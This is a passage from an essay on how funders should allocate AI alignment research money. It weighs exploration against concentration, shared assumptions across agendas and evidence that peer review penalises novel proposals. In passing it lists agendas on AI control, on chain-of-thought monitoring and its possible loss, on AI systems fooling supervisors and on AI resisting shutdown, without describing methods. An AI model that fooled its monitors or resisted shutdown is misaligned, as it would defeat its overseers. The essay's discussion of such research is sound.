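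Another argument for concentrating funding is that alignment has no agreed measure of progress. In cancer research, clinical trials eventually separate many of the treatments that work from those that don't, even when funders spread money carelessly. Some alignment researchers worry that their field has no equivalent, so many small grants would mostly produce work that nobody can sort into good and bad. Good results would become harder to find, and newcomers would learn their standards from mostly mediocre work.

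Suppose the one-year trial in the earlier example gives the right answer only 80% of the time, whether or not the approach works. Out of 100 such approaches, 10 work, and 8 of these pass the trial. The other 90 don't work, but 18 of them pass anyway. Only 8 of the 26 that pass work, so a funder that switches to one of them can expect about 12.3 units a year, not much better than the 10 it already had. The break-even time rises from 3 years to 11. The trial helps little here because most new approaches fail, so most of those that pass are false positives.

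But a funder who can't tell whether small projects are working may also be unable to tell whether a large one is, and the large one puts more money at stake. Resolution would presumably reply that its kind of research is easier to check. It says theoretical work has more sources of ground truth than efforts to improve a score on an empirical test. This seems true when checking whether a proof is valid, but it is much harder to establish whether the proof's assumptions hold for real AI systems. Favouring whatever gives fast feedback is also risky, since the most serious failures may be in systems that researchers can't yet test.

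One could fairly call the Resolution grant a very large exploration under a single management, rather than a simple choice of exploitation over exploration. The organisation is new, plans a portfolio of interacting research areas, and says it will either speed up progress towards higher-confidence alignment or find evidence of why alignment is hard. It also has a small budget for regranting, part of which will go to alignment research elsewhere. However, the conditions on the last $52 million concern growth, not research results. If Coefficient Giving wants to treat the grant as a trial, it will have to decide separately what would count as failure.

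### The case for exploration

One argument for exploration comes from the nature of the problem. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, the philosopher Adrian Currie (2018) worries that modern science isn't creative enough to deal with threats to human survival, including those from AI. He distinguishes cold searches, in which researchers methodically try ideas close to what they already believe, from hot searches, in which they jump to distant ones. He considers science creative to the extent that researchers as a group are likely to explore a wide range of solutions.

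Currie thinks present incentives favour cold searches. He builds on a historical argument by Kyle Stanford, another philosopher, that scientists have become more dependent on the approval of their peers, who now have to approve their grants. Applicants also usually have to state in advance what they will find out. The head of a big laboratory who gambles on a radical idea also risks the careers of everyone who works there. Young scientists have even more reason to be careful, since only three or four in a hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post.

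Currie says this may be fine for much of science, but he thinks existential risks are different because they are largely unprecedented and involve complicated systems that researchers can't isolate and study piece by piece. Researchers also don't know which questions or disciplines will matter. When they know so little about where good solutions are, staying close to familiar ideas might be just as risky as jumping to a distant one.

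This applies quite well to alignment, where an agenda's success on today's models may be weak evidence about future ones. But Currie's argument is informal, and he doesn't measure how much creativity a field needs or has. He describes his list of causes as speculative, and several of them are features of universities, while much alignment research happens in companies and nonprofits. But alignment clearly does have centralised funding, which he also blames.

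Schneider (2020), in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, objects that the link between creativity and good science is less clear than Currie's account requires. He argues that remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli challenge the account, and concludes that nobody yet understands well how creativity, conservatism and the health of a field are related. A field could have too much of what Currie wants. If alignment researchers kept jumping to new ideas before anyone had developed the old ones, they would score well on creativity but might make little progress. Currie partly concedes this when he says that his definition doesn't clearly distinguish a creative search from a chaotic one.

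So Currie doesn't give a funder a reason to prefer whatever is strangest. His more useful point is that a group can search widely even if none of its members do. Five patient, focused teams with very different approaches could cover more ground than fifty restless individuals. A funder with enough money for several teams could then have critical mass within each team and variety between them.

Philanthropists have another argument for exploration, which applies even if science is not too conservative. In *Hits-based giving*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) described the approach of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 on average, so he would treat them as equally good. If the possible success was large enough, Open Philanthropy was willing to support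 work that was over 90% likely to fail.

Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of what philanthropy achieves. One of his examples is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. Another is Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He thought philanthropists were well placed to bet on such successes because they don't need to earn a profit or persuade a wide public. He acknowledged that his examples might reflect survivorship bias, since people remember the successes and it is hard to count the failures.

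Hits-based giving doesn't by itself justify the new approach in the worked example. A 10% chance of 40 units is worth 4, which is less than 10, so on a single year's returns Karnofsky would choose the established agenda. The new approach would have to yield 100 units a year if it succeeded to match the established agenda. The trial is justified at lower yields because a success can continue for years after the funder has stopped paying for the failures. The two arguments support each other, but a proposal with a spectacular best case may still be a poor choice if nobody will learn anything from its failure.

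The $250,000 grant made in 2019 to what became MATS is a good example of a hit. MATS now accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and Coefficient Giving says MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. The foundation also says its early AI grants felt highly speculative and that it gave grantees a lot of freedom to try different approaches. One such success could make up for many failed grants, but nobody can calculate the overall return without a list of the failures.

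Conditions in 2019 were also unusually good for exploration. The field was tiny and short of talent and strategic clarity, so there were few established agendas to fund instead. MATS also had years to grow, which a student project starting today may not have.

### Changing the inputs

Much of the disagreement is about the inputs in the worked example. The first row of the table below repeats the original case with five years left, and each later row changes one input from that case. The middle column gives the time horizon at which a trial taking the whole budget breaks even. The last column gives the new approach's share of the budget during the trial if returns are logarithmic.

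| Case | Break-even horizon | Share during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Original case, with five years left | 3 years | 62% |
| Two years left | 3 years | 41% |
| New approach has a 5% chance of working | 6.3 years | 44% |
| Trial gives the right answer 80% of the time | 11 years | 39% |
| Success yields 100 units a year | 1 year | 82% |
| Established agenda yields 5 units a year | 1.3 years | 78% |
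| Trial takes three months | 9 months | 86% |

Supporters of exploration tend to accept the assumptions in the rows with high shares, while supporters of concentration tend to accept those in the rows with low shares. The latter expect little time, or doubt that a small project will produce a result anyone can interpret. Karnofsky's argument is about how large a success would be, and Currie's is mainly a reason to lower one's estimate of the established agenda. The largest share, 86%, applies only to the three-month trial, so it amounts to about 4% of a five-year budget.

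The inputs can also offset each other. Suppose a funder expects only two years but thinks the established agenda is worth 5 units a year, perhaps because it has an even chance of failing on more capable systems. The share is then 60%, almost the same as in the original case. Expecting short timelines is therefore not enough to justify concentrating on established work. The funder must also believe that the established work will probably succeed, or that no trial can finish and give a clear answer in time.

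The table leaves out critical mass, the minimum funding a trial needs to be useful, which can matter more than anything in the table. If the calculated share is below that minimum, the funder must either pay the full price or skip the trial. Small funders will often face this choice. A funder as large as Coefficient Giving can afford both the Resolution grant and hundreds of small trials, so it is more likely to be short of staff time than money.

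The share reserved for exploration needs to apply to grantmakers' time as well as money, because a shortage of time can limit exploration even when the budget is generous. Coefficient Giving says that helping to create a new grantee takes far more work per dollar at first than giving more to an existing one, though it can lead to more capacity and impact later. If a funder reserves 20% of its money for unfamiliar approaches but only 5% of its grantmakers' hours, the money will probably go unspent or go to people the staff already know.

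No study establishes the right percentage for alignment. A funder can still estimate how long a typical trial takes, how much it costs and how often its result would be clear enough to act on, and compare that with the time it thinks is left. It makes sense to set the share before reading the proposals, so that unusual ones don't have to compete with established teams for all their funding. The funder should revisit the share as trials finish or its estimate of the time left changes. It should count a new approach as a separate trial only if it could succeed where the others fail, because ten trials likely to fail for the same reasons may teach little more than one.

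## Checking whether the funded projects are really different bets

The number of projects in a portfolio is a poor guide to the chance that at least one will work, because they may all fail for the same reason. Suppose a funder supports ten projects whose outcomes are independent, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%.

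Now suppose all ten projects need the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is false, every project fails. If it is true, each project independently has a 20% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, so reviewers who rate them one at a time will see no difference. But the overall chance of at least one success is now half of 89%, or about 45%.

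Adding more projects of the same kind hardly helps. Twenty would raise the chance of at least one success to 49%, and no number could raise it above 50%, whereas twenty independent projects would have an 88% chance. Splitting the ten projects between both sides of the assumption helps much more. If five need it to be true and five need it to be false, the chance is 67%.

Adding an eleventh project that shares the same assumption as the other ten, with the usual 10% chance of success, raises the portfolio's chance of success by about one percentage point. An unrelated project would add as much with only a 2% chance of success. So a funder can be right to pick a proposal that reviewers think is one-fifth as likely to work. In practice, though, nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 0.2% chance, and many unrelated proposals have almost no chance of success.

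These figures also assume that one success is enough. If alignment needs at least two of the ten methods to work, the correlated portfolio is better, with a 31% chance against 26% for the independent one, because its successes tend to come together. Alignment probably involves both situations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan, which has two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that doesn't pursue bad goals, and the second is to limit the harm if it pursues them anyway. The second line is a backup, so it matters a lot that the two don't fail together. But the first line needs both good oversight of the model and training methods that use that oversight, and a funder would want those to succeed in the same circumstances.

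### Mapping what the projects assume

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna suggested a way to look for shared assumptions. She argued that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She used this standard to defend the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose theoretical work was controversial, saying that no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions.

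Her main example was the assumption that future AI will resemble present AI. Researchers who believe this tend to run tests on existing systems, while those who don't tend to work from first principles or look for safer designs. She added that researchers might learn something general from tests on current systems even if future systems are different.

A funder can turn this into a procedure:

1. List the live agendas, including those that other funders support.
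2. For each one, write down what has to be true for it to help. Cover at least how advanced AI will be built, what access the researchers have, and how soon advanced AI arrives.
3. Mark the assumptions that several projects share, and estimate how likely each is to be true.
4. Look for plausible assumptions that no project covers.

For the first step, the most recent survey of the field is the third annual *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, in which Arb Research sorted about 800 links into about 70 research agendas. It covers the year to the end of November 2025, so it is already a year old. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and say they mostly captured work that is ready to be written up as a paper, so a funder looking for early ideas will have to ask researchers what is missing.

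Counting agendas also doesn't show how large each one is. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, repeatedly adjusting a model according to how it behaves. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), a page on the review's website, gives an estimate of 2 to 20 for that agenda, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

The second step is harder because few teams publish their assumptions. Arb Research attributes about ten assumptions to iterative alignment, among them that progress will be fairly smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Shah and colleagues are unusual in stating their own assumptions and what follows from each. For example, they think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they prefer methods that developers could quickly add to current training. They also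 assume that general capabilities won't jump suddenly without a jump in inputs such as computing power. This lets them test their methods as models improve and leave the most powerful systems for later. An outside funder could decide whether anyone else should work now on what they leave for later.

### Five agendas compared

The table applies the second step to five real agendas. The assumptions about AI are based mainly on Arb Research's descriptions, while the entries on access and timing are inferences from the kind of work each agenda involves.

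| Agenda | What it assumes about advanced AI | Access it needs | When it has to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour) | Models still reason in readable text that reflects what they do | The full reasoning text | Now, and for as long as the reasoning stays readable |
| AI control | Early powerful systems may work against their overseers but can't yet defeat good safeguards | The ability to restrict and watch a model at work | While systems are still in that range |
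| Reverse engineering (working out the algorithm inside a network) | Systems are still neural networks, and their workings break down into parts people can understand | The model's weights and internal activity | Before people have to rely on systems they can't check |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Weak supervision still works when the gap in ability is large | The ability to train models of different strengths | Before models outgrow human supervision |
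| Agent foundations (the mathematics of goals and agency) | A general theory can describe powerful systems, whatever they are made of | None | Early enough to turn the theory into a design |

The first four agendas all need results from present models to carry over to later ones. A funder who supported only those four would have a variety of methods but would be making one large bet on that assumption. Agent foundations is the only one of the five that could survive a complete change in how people build AI, though it also seems the most likely to be finished too late. It may well have the lowest chance of success, but it would tend to succeed in different circumstances from the others, which is why a 2% project is worth funding in the arithmetic above.

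Access to the AI companies' models is another shared assumption. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. If the companies gave outsiders less access, independent teams on the first four agendas would all have to fall back on models with public weights.

An agenda's name is not always a good guide to what a project assumes. A control project whose monitor reads the model's reasoning shares the main weakness of chain-of-thought monitoring, but one whose monitor sees only the model's actions does not. Two interpretability projects may also rest on different assumptions. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), another page from the Shallow Review, describes using lightweight tools on specific safety problems. This work could succeed even if nobody ever fully reverse-engineers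 a model.

### Testing or protecting a shared assumption

When projects share an assumption, it is sometimes better to fund work that makes the assumption more likely to hold than to fund a project that doesn't need it. In the opening example, adding ten more projects that rely on the assumption would raise the chance of at least one success from 45% to 49%. Raising the probability that the assumption holds from 50% to 70% would bring that chance to 62%.

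People can influence whether the assumption of readable reasoning holds. Korbak (2025) argues in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that monitoring works at present because current models have to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems and cannot easily leave things out, even when instructed to. But their reasoning could drift away from legible English, training pressure could distort it directly or indirectly, or new model designs could move it out of text altogether.

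The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) also warns that technical and commercial pressures could end this kind of monitoring. The forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, recommends standards for measuring how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and wants developers to consider the results when they decide how to build and release models. If several of a funder's projects depend on readable reasoning, paying for those measurements might do more good than funding another monitoring project, and would at least give early warning if all of those projects were in trouble.

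### Finding assumptions and problems nobody covers

The fourth step is easier with a list of problems to check against. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), also from the Shallow Review, counts the agendas that address each of 13 problems on a list by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. Twenty-nine agendas address the risk that goals learned in training carry over badly to new situations, and 26 address the risk that a superintelligent system fools its human supervisors. Only six address the reasons an AI system might have to resist being shut down or modified. None address the problem that a plan good enough to solve alignment may be too complex for people to check.

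The counts are most useful for deciding what to ask researchers about. A problem with a low count may not be neglected, because the list reflects one view of the field and the labels are the reviewers' best guesses. For example, three agendas address the risk that someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first, but much of the work on that risk is policy, which the review leaves out. Even 29 agendas on one problem aren't necessarily wasteful, since they could approach it from very different assumptions.

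A gap in one funder's portfolio may not be a gap in the field. For example, none of the five agendas in the table deals with interactions among AI systems, but Arb Research lists several that do. It also lists one that starts from the possibility that later AI will run on very different hardware, in which case tools for reading and steering today's networks would not transfer.

### The argument for neglected approaches

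Some organisations deliberately look for overlooked ideas. AE Studio, a software consultancy that puts its profits into research, argues that researchers have properly explored only a few of the vast number of plausible approaches to alignment. The popular approaches may be the best of a group of similar ideas rather than the best overall, so it wants to try many neglected ones. It calculates that if 100 neglected approaches each had a 1% chance of being crucial, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was. With 1,000 approaches, the chance would be over 99%.

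AE Studio says it treats the approaches as independent for simplicity, but its conclusion depends heavily on that independence. The approaches might instead all rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If each had a 2% chance of working when the assumption was true, the chance that at least one worked would be 43% with 100 approaches and 50% with 1,000. Approaches can easily end up sharing assumptions. Five of AE Studio's own ten examples rely on neuroscience or brain–computer interfaces, a field in which the company already had expertise. Choosing projects that suit a team's expertise is sensible, but it makes the ten ideas less independent.

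An unpopular approach can also rest on the same assumptions as popular ones. The Shallow Review's entry *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that this work has 15 full-time staff. The reviewers classify this approach as engineering aimed at the average case, meaning it should help if alignment turns out to be moderately difficult. They classify chain-of-thought monitoring the same way. These labels are crude, but the overlap suggests that a funder should check what a neglected approach assumes before counting it as diversification.

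The nonprofit FAR.AI also looks for overlooked work, specifically projects too big for universities and not profitable enough for companies, but it narrows its choices sooner. On its *Research* page, it says it explores "a diverse portfolio of technical research agendas" and scales up only the most promising. This would suit a funder who wants variety at first but doubts that small projects can achieve much.

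AI companies have a different reason to fund variety. Explaining its February 2026 grant to the Alignment Project, OpenAI writes that much of its own alignment work goes into methods meant to keep pace with more capable models. But a fundamental breakthrough in AI might change the problem so much that today's dominant methods no longer scale. OpenAI says it would then be especially important to have people outside the labs doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work".

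This is a good argument, and notable coming from a company with a large stake in the dominant methods. But OpenAI does not choose which projects its grant funds. It leaves that to the UK AI Security Institute, which protects the programme's independence but also means the institute has to check whether the projects share assumptions.

### When researchers agree because they are right

People usually reply that researchers may have converged on an approach because it is the best one. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a version of this argument in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He thought people have to follow the alignment problem through several layers before they see the main obstacles, and that their views become more alike the longer they work on it. He said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had come from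 very different directions and were all working on basically the same question of what abstractions are and where human concepts come from.

If Wentworth is right, some of the field's diversity is just inexperience, and funding more of it means paying people to repeat old mistakes. But agreement is strong evidence only if people reached it separately. In the same AXRP interview, Wentworth said his views were not completely independent of MIRI's, since he had followed its work for years and attended its summer programme. He also said that many people with similar exposure to MIRI, including some of its own staff, had not come to share its best-known views. Another researcher, quoted by Arb Research, describes a decade in which colleagues' views mostly diverged before suddenly converging. These are individual impressions, and nobody seems to have measured whether experienced alignment researchers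 agree more than newcomers do.

A funder who sees several teams converge on an approach could therefore ask where each started and what changed its mind. Their agreement is a good reason to put more money into the approach if they began with different assumptions and evidence, but a much weaker one if they had the same mentor or were all applying to the same funder. Even when an approach is the best one, the tenth team working on it may add less than the first team working on something else.

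### What simulations of scientists suggest

Philosophers of science have used simulations to study how a community can agree too early. Zollman (2007) adapted a model from economics to scientists who share results through a network. The model is a version of the bandit problem in which many gamblers can see some of one another's results. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a simple version with two options, one that works half the time and another that works slightly more often. The scientists don't know which is better. In each round, everyone tries the option they think is better, sees their own results and their neighbours', and updates their beliefs.

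Most communities eventually settle on the better option. But if its early results happen to be bad, everyone who sees them may switch to the worse one. Nobody then tests the better option, so nothing can correct the mistake. Zollman found that communities whose members knew less about one another's results were more reliable, because bad luck in one place didn't lead everyone to abandon the better option. They were also slower to reach the right answer.

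*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O’Connor, 2022) reviews the research that followed. Transient diversity is a period in which scientists pursue different options before they agree. In these models, many things can produce it, including stubbornness, mild confirmation bias and distrust between groups. All of them also delay agreement, and too much of any one can leave a community permanently divided.

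Wu and O'Connor retell Zollman's later example, the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 an influential but flawed study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they settled on acid as the cause. Warren and Marshall overturned this view only in the 1980s. If fewer people had known about the 1954 study, some might have kept looking for bacteria.

Some early diversity helps in many versions of the model, but the benefit of limiting communication is less robust. Wu and O'Connor report that Rosenstock and colleagues challenged it in 2017. Almost every community solves easy problems anyway, and on hard ones, restricting communication improves the final answer but keeps useful data from people for a long time. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) tested the idea on a network built from real contact data, in which links come and go. That community could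 also reach the right answer, though less often on harder problems, and it took much longer than communities with fixed links. Most of the fixed networks never settled on the wrong answer, apparently because they were large.

Experiments with people have also had conflicting results. Wu and O'Connor describe an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which teams of six built new technologies from earlier ones. Teams whose members saw every innovation failed to find the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams often found them. But Mason and Watts found that groups generally did worse when their members were less connected.

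Alignment is hard, and some of its agendas have only a handful of researchers, so early agreement could be dangerous. But in the models, scientists can easily see whether a test succeeded, which is often untrue in alignment. In most of them, testing one option also reveals nothing about the others. That doesn't hold for agendas that share an assumption, and the correlation between them is useful because one good test of the assumption is informative about all of them.

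Wu and O'Connor advise against limiting communication as a general policy. They would prefer funders to give most of their money to the most promising theories and smaller sums to less promising ones, with long-term grants to protect labs that would otherwise lose support. This is easier to coordinate when one or two funders dominate a field, as in alignment, but it also depends more on those funders' opinion of what is promising. Temporarily isolating teams can still be useful for checking a result. For example, four Event Horizon Telescope teams made separate images of a black hole before comparing them. An alignment funder could likewise pay two teams to separately test an important shared assumption.

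AI companies may have tested some of these assumptions. In one of Wu's models, a small group that reads everyone else's results but doesn't share its own tends to learn more than the rest of the community. Wu and O'Connor compare this with industrial research and suggest requiring companies to share their findings after a set period. An alignment funder can't require that, but before funding a test, it can ask researchers at these companies what they have already tried.

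## Whether expert review penalises risky and novel proposals

A funder can decide how much to spend on exploration and which assumptions to cover, and still end up with conventional projects if the experts who score the proposals mark down unusual ones. Many scientists are sure that experts do this, and the evidence partly supports them. At the NIH, risky grants seem to do worse than safe ones, while novel grants do better than conventional ones.

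### Four kinds of research risk

The economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan distinguish four reasons a project can be risky, and *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) illustrates them with cases from medicine.

Scientific risk is the chance that the idea behind a project is wrong. Early work on cancer immunotherapy had a lot of it, because researchers doubted that a treatment could attack tumours and spare normal tissue. Execution risk is the chance that the team can't carry out the work. By the late 1970s biologists knew how to splice genes, so few doubted that they could in principle use the method to make insulin, but the practical obstacles were large. The insulin teams were also racing each other, so they faced competitive risk, the chance that another team succeeds first. Career risk is the chance that a project succeeds but colleagues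 reject it anyway, as happened to Ignaz Semmelweis when his evidence for handwashing contradicted prevailing medical opinion.

A small team that wants to test an alignment method on much larger models might face four risks at once: the method may fail, the team may not get enough computing power, an AI company may publish first, and other researchers may not care about the result.

A funder shouldn't treat these risks alike. It can reasonably mark down a team that probably can't do the work. Scientific risk is a weaker reason to mark a proposal down, because funders often support exploration to find out the answer. Competitive and career risk fall mostly on the researcher, since the field gets the result whoever publishes it. A reviewer who calls a proposal "risky" could mean any of these risks, so the funder should ask which one.

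### What happened to risky NIH grants

The NIH's standard grant for researchers with their own laboratories, the R01, runs for a few years. The researcher can then apply for a renewal, and a panel of experts scores the application. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied 103,164 of these grant cycles between 1980 and 2015 to see which ones the NIH renewed. It renewed about 45%.

The researchers didn't have the proposals, so they judged how risky a grant was from the papers it produced. Two of their four measures use the subject headings that indexers at the National Library of Medicine attach to every paper. The table compares the riskiest tenth with the least risky tenth on each measure, using figures from the February 2025 version of the paper.

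| Measure | What counts as risky | Shortfall in renewal rate | Shortfall after allowing for the publication record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap in citation rank between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Disruptiveness | A paper that later researchers cite without the work it drew on | 11.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Leaving one's earlier work | Many pairs of subject headings that the researcher had not used in the previous five years | 6.9 points | 9.2 points |
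| Standing apart from the field | Many pairs that no other grant from the same institute and review panel covered that year | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |

Azoulay and Greenblatt write these gaps as percentages, but their tables show that the gaps are in percentage points. The first is a drop of 9.5 points from a renewal rate of about 46%, which is a relative drop of roughly a fifth.

The figure for disruptiveness is weaker evidence than it looks. Azoulay and Greenblatt ranked each grant's most disruptive paper against all medical papers from the same year, so the top and bottom groups are not actual tenths of the grants. Most of the gap also comes from the bottom group, whose renewal rate was 8.9 points above the middle group's. The most disruptive grants were only 2.2 points below the middle group, and slightly above it once Azoulay and Greenblatt allowed for publications.

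It is not obvious whether the estimate should adjust for publications. There is a case for adjusting, because reviewers look at what a grant has produced and productive researchers may take different risks from unproductive ones. But a risky project may produce fewer or less prominent papers because it is risky, in which case adjusting removes part of the effect that Azoulay and Greenblatt wanted to measure. They report both estimates and claim only a correlation.

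Some researchers may not have applied for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt think most did, because the success rate of renewal applications in 2015 (34.5%) was close to the share of all grants in their sample that the NIH renewed that year (35.9%). They also had no data on proposals that the NIH initially turned down, and they left out grants that produced no papers. Both omissions probably remove some of the riskiest projects, so the true penalty could be larger. But they had to assume that a grant that was risky in one cycle would be about as risky in the next.

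Even a modest penalty compounds over repeated renewals, and Azoulay and Greenblatt found no sign that it fades at later ones. If the NIH renewed the safest grants 51% of the time and the riskiest 42%, roughly as the first row of the table implies, 13% of the safest projects would still be funded after three renewals, compared with 7% of the riskiest.

Some researchers had described a move into new topics in their original proposals, and the panels had approved it. When they made the move, the penalty was about as large as for researchers whose proposals had stayed closer to their old work. This should worry any funder who encourages grantees to change direction.

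The NIH was more likely to renew novel grants, by about as much as it was less likely to renew risky ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty as the share of a grant's subject-heading pairs that had first appeared in any medical paper within the previous three years. Controlling for novelty barely changed the penalties for risk.

### Novelty in first-time competitions

Most other studies have found that novelty hurts an applicant. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which they chose which reviewers would evaluate each research proposal. They counted a proposal as novel if many of its pairs of keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. *Funding Breakthrough Research*, a review by Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), reports that more novel proposals received worse evaluations, and that this result was due to the particularly novel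 ones. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts make systematic errors when they judge work beyond current knowledge.

The reviewers in that experiment did not know who had written the proposals, so the applicants' reputations can't explain the result. But most funders show reviewers the names. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, therefore studied SINERGIA, a Swiss programme that funds teams to do breakthrough research. It received 255 applications from 2008 to 2012 and funded 114. Ayoubi and colleagues called a scientist novel if, in the previous three years, he or she had published a paper citing two journals that nobody had cited together before. At least 20 later papers also had to cite the same pair within five years.

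Applications led by a novel scientist, or with a larger share of novel scientists on the team, got lower scores on average and were less likely to be funded. The rule about later papers excludes odd combinations that led nowhere, which makes this result more troubling. However, reviewers often couldn't have known yet which combinations would catch on. Novel scientists were more likely to apply than other researchers at Swiss universities.

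The European Research Council (ERC) is a harder test because it was founded in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research and tells its panels so. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) analysed 8,717 applications from the ERC's first seven years. They also measured novelty by new pairs of cited journals, but used a stricter threshold, counting an applicant as highly novel only if a paper of theirs from the previous five years was among the most novel 1% in its field. About 14% of applicants met this threshold.

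In the raw figures, these applicants did about as well as everyone else. But they were also more likely to have a paper among the most cited 1% of their field, and the ERC strongly favours highly cited people. Once Veugelers and colleagues allowed for citations and other differences, a penalty appeared. Their estimates are in units that are hard to interpret directly, but for an applicant who would have a 10% chance of funding with neither kind of paper, they imply roughly these chances:

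- a highly novel paper only: 7%
- a highly cited paper only: 20%
- both: 15%

So having also done very novel work cut a highly cited applicant's chance of success by about a quarter. The penalty was somewhat larger for early-career applicants. It was smaller when Veugelers and colleagues used the most novel 5% of papers instead of 1%, which suggests that panels object mainly to extreme novelty. The raw figures could still somewhat reassure a funder who only wants to know whether applicants with novel work get through.

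Franzoni and Veugelers also describe a newer study by Feliciani and colleagues of ten years of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. But after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones with the same average score, budget and call. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals overall, so this is a relative reduction of 7–9%.

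### Why the findings on novelty conflict

| Study | What counted as novel | Decision | Result for novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and Greenblatt | Grants whose papers used recent pairs of topics | Renewal | Better |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Proposals with unpublished pairs of keywords | Experimental scores | Worse |
| Ayoubi and colleagues | People who had cited new pairs of journals | New award | Worse |
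| Veugelers and colleagues | The same, but only the most extreme 1% of papers | New award | Worse after adjustment |
| Feliciani and colleagues | Proposals with new terms or combinations | New award | Same scores, fewer awards |

The findings conflict partly because the studies measure novelty differently. A laboratory can score high on Azoulay and Greenblatt's measure by joining a trend that other people started two years ago, whereas Boudreau and colleagues counted only combinations that nobody had published. Reviewers may well like recognisably current work and distrust work unlike anything they have seen. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that a cautious agency might prefer "safe" forms of novelty. This can't be the whole explanation, because Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020) found that the NIH was more likely to support papers built on ideas seven to ten years old than papers built on newer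 or older ones. They compared papers with and without NIH support, while Azoulay and Greenblatt compared grants that the NIH had already funded.

How reviewers treat novel proposals also depends on whether they are judging a new application or a renewal. At renewal they can see what a novel idea has produced, whereas in a new competition they have to guess what it will produce. The proposals that most alarmed reviewers also never reach renewal, because they didn't win a first grant.

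The Swiss and European studies also measured the novelty of applicants' past papers rather than their proposals. An applicant who once wrote a very unusual paper may have submitted an ordinary proposal, and the panel may have disliked something else about their record. The Harvard and Novo Nordisk studies avoid this problem because they measured the proposals themselves, and both found a penalty. For first grants, the evidence points fairly consistently towards a penalty for high novelty, though its size varies and the Novo Nordisk estimate is small.

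This evidence leaves open whether reviewers penalise risk in first-time competitions. Veugelers and colleagues treat novelty as a proxy for risk because citation counts vary more among very novel papers. But in the NIH data, the correlations between novelty and the four measures of risk ranged only from −0.07 to 0.32.

### How reviewers could produce a penalty without meaning to

Demands for preliminary data are the most familiar explanation. Stephan and Franzoni (2023), in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, recall the saying "No crystal, no grant" from the days when one NIH institute judged proposals to work out the structure of proteins. The NIH stopped scoring preliminary results separately years ago, but many people suspect that the overall score still reflects them. Early ideas have few results behind them, so under such a rule researchers must remove much of the risk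 before they get funding.

Reviewers also seem to care more about whether a project will work than about how valuable it would be. Franzoni and Veugelers cite an analysis in which scores for a proposal's methods counted about twice as much as scores for its potential impact. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, found that reviewers' judgements of risk dominated their evaluations, and that differences in these judgements help to explain why reviewers disagree. The reviewers' own tolerance for risk did not predict their scores, so recruiting people who describe themselves as risk-tolerant may not be enough to make a funder's decisions bolder.

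Even a reviewer who sees a risky proposal's potential may have no way to record it. If the form asks for one impact score from 1 to 6, a proposal with a small chance of a breakthrough and one that is almost certain to produce a minor result may both get a 2, and then the panel can't tell them apart.

Disagreement among reviewers can also lower a proposal's scores. Lane and colleagues tested what happens when reviewers see one another's scores. According to Stephan and Franzoni's description of the experiment, reviewers tended to lower their score when a colleague had been more critical, but there was no evidence that they raised it when a colleague had been more enthusiastic.

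Suppose two reviewers give one proposal 9 and 5 out of 10, and both give another proposal 7, so the averages are equal. After they compare scores, the reviewer who gave the 9 lowers it to 7, and the other keeps the 5. The first proposal's average falls to 6, so the second proposal wins, although neither reviewer thought it was outstanding.

Averaging alone can hurt a proposal that divides reviewers. Carson and colleagues point out in *Choose Your Moments* that funding agencies typically use a simple average and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. If an agency funds only proposals averaging 8 or more, it rejects one with scores of 9 and 5, and the average of 7 hides that one expert was keen.

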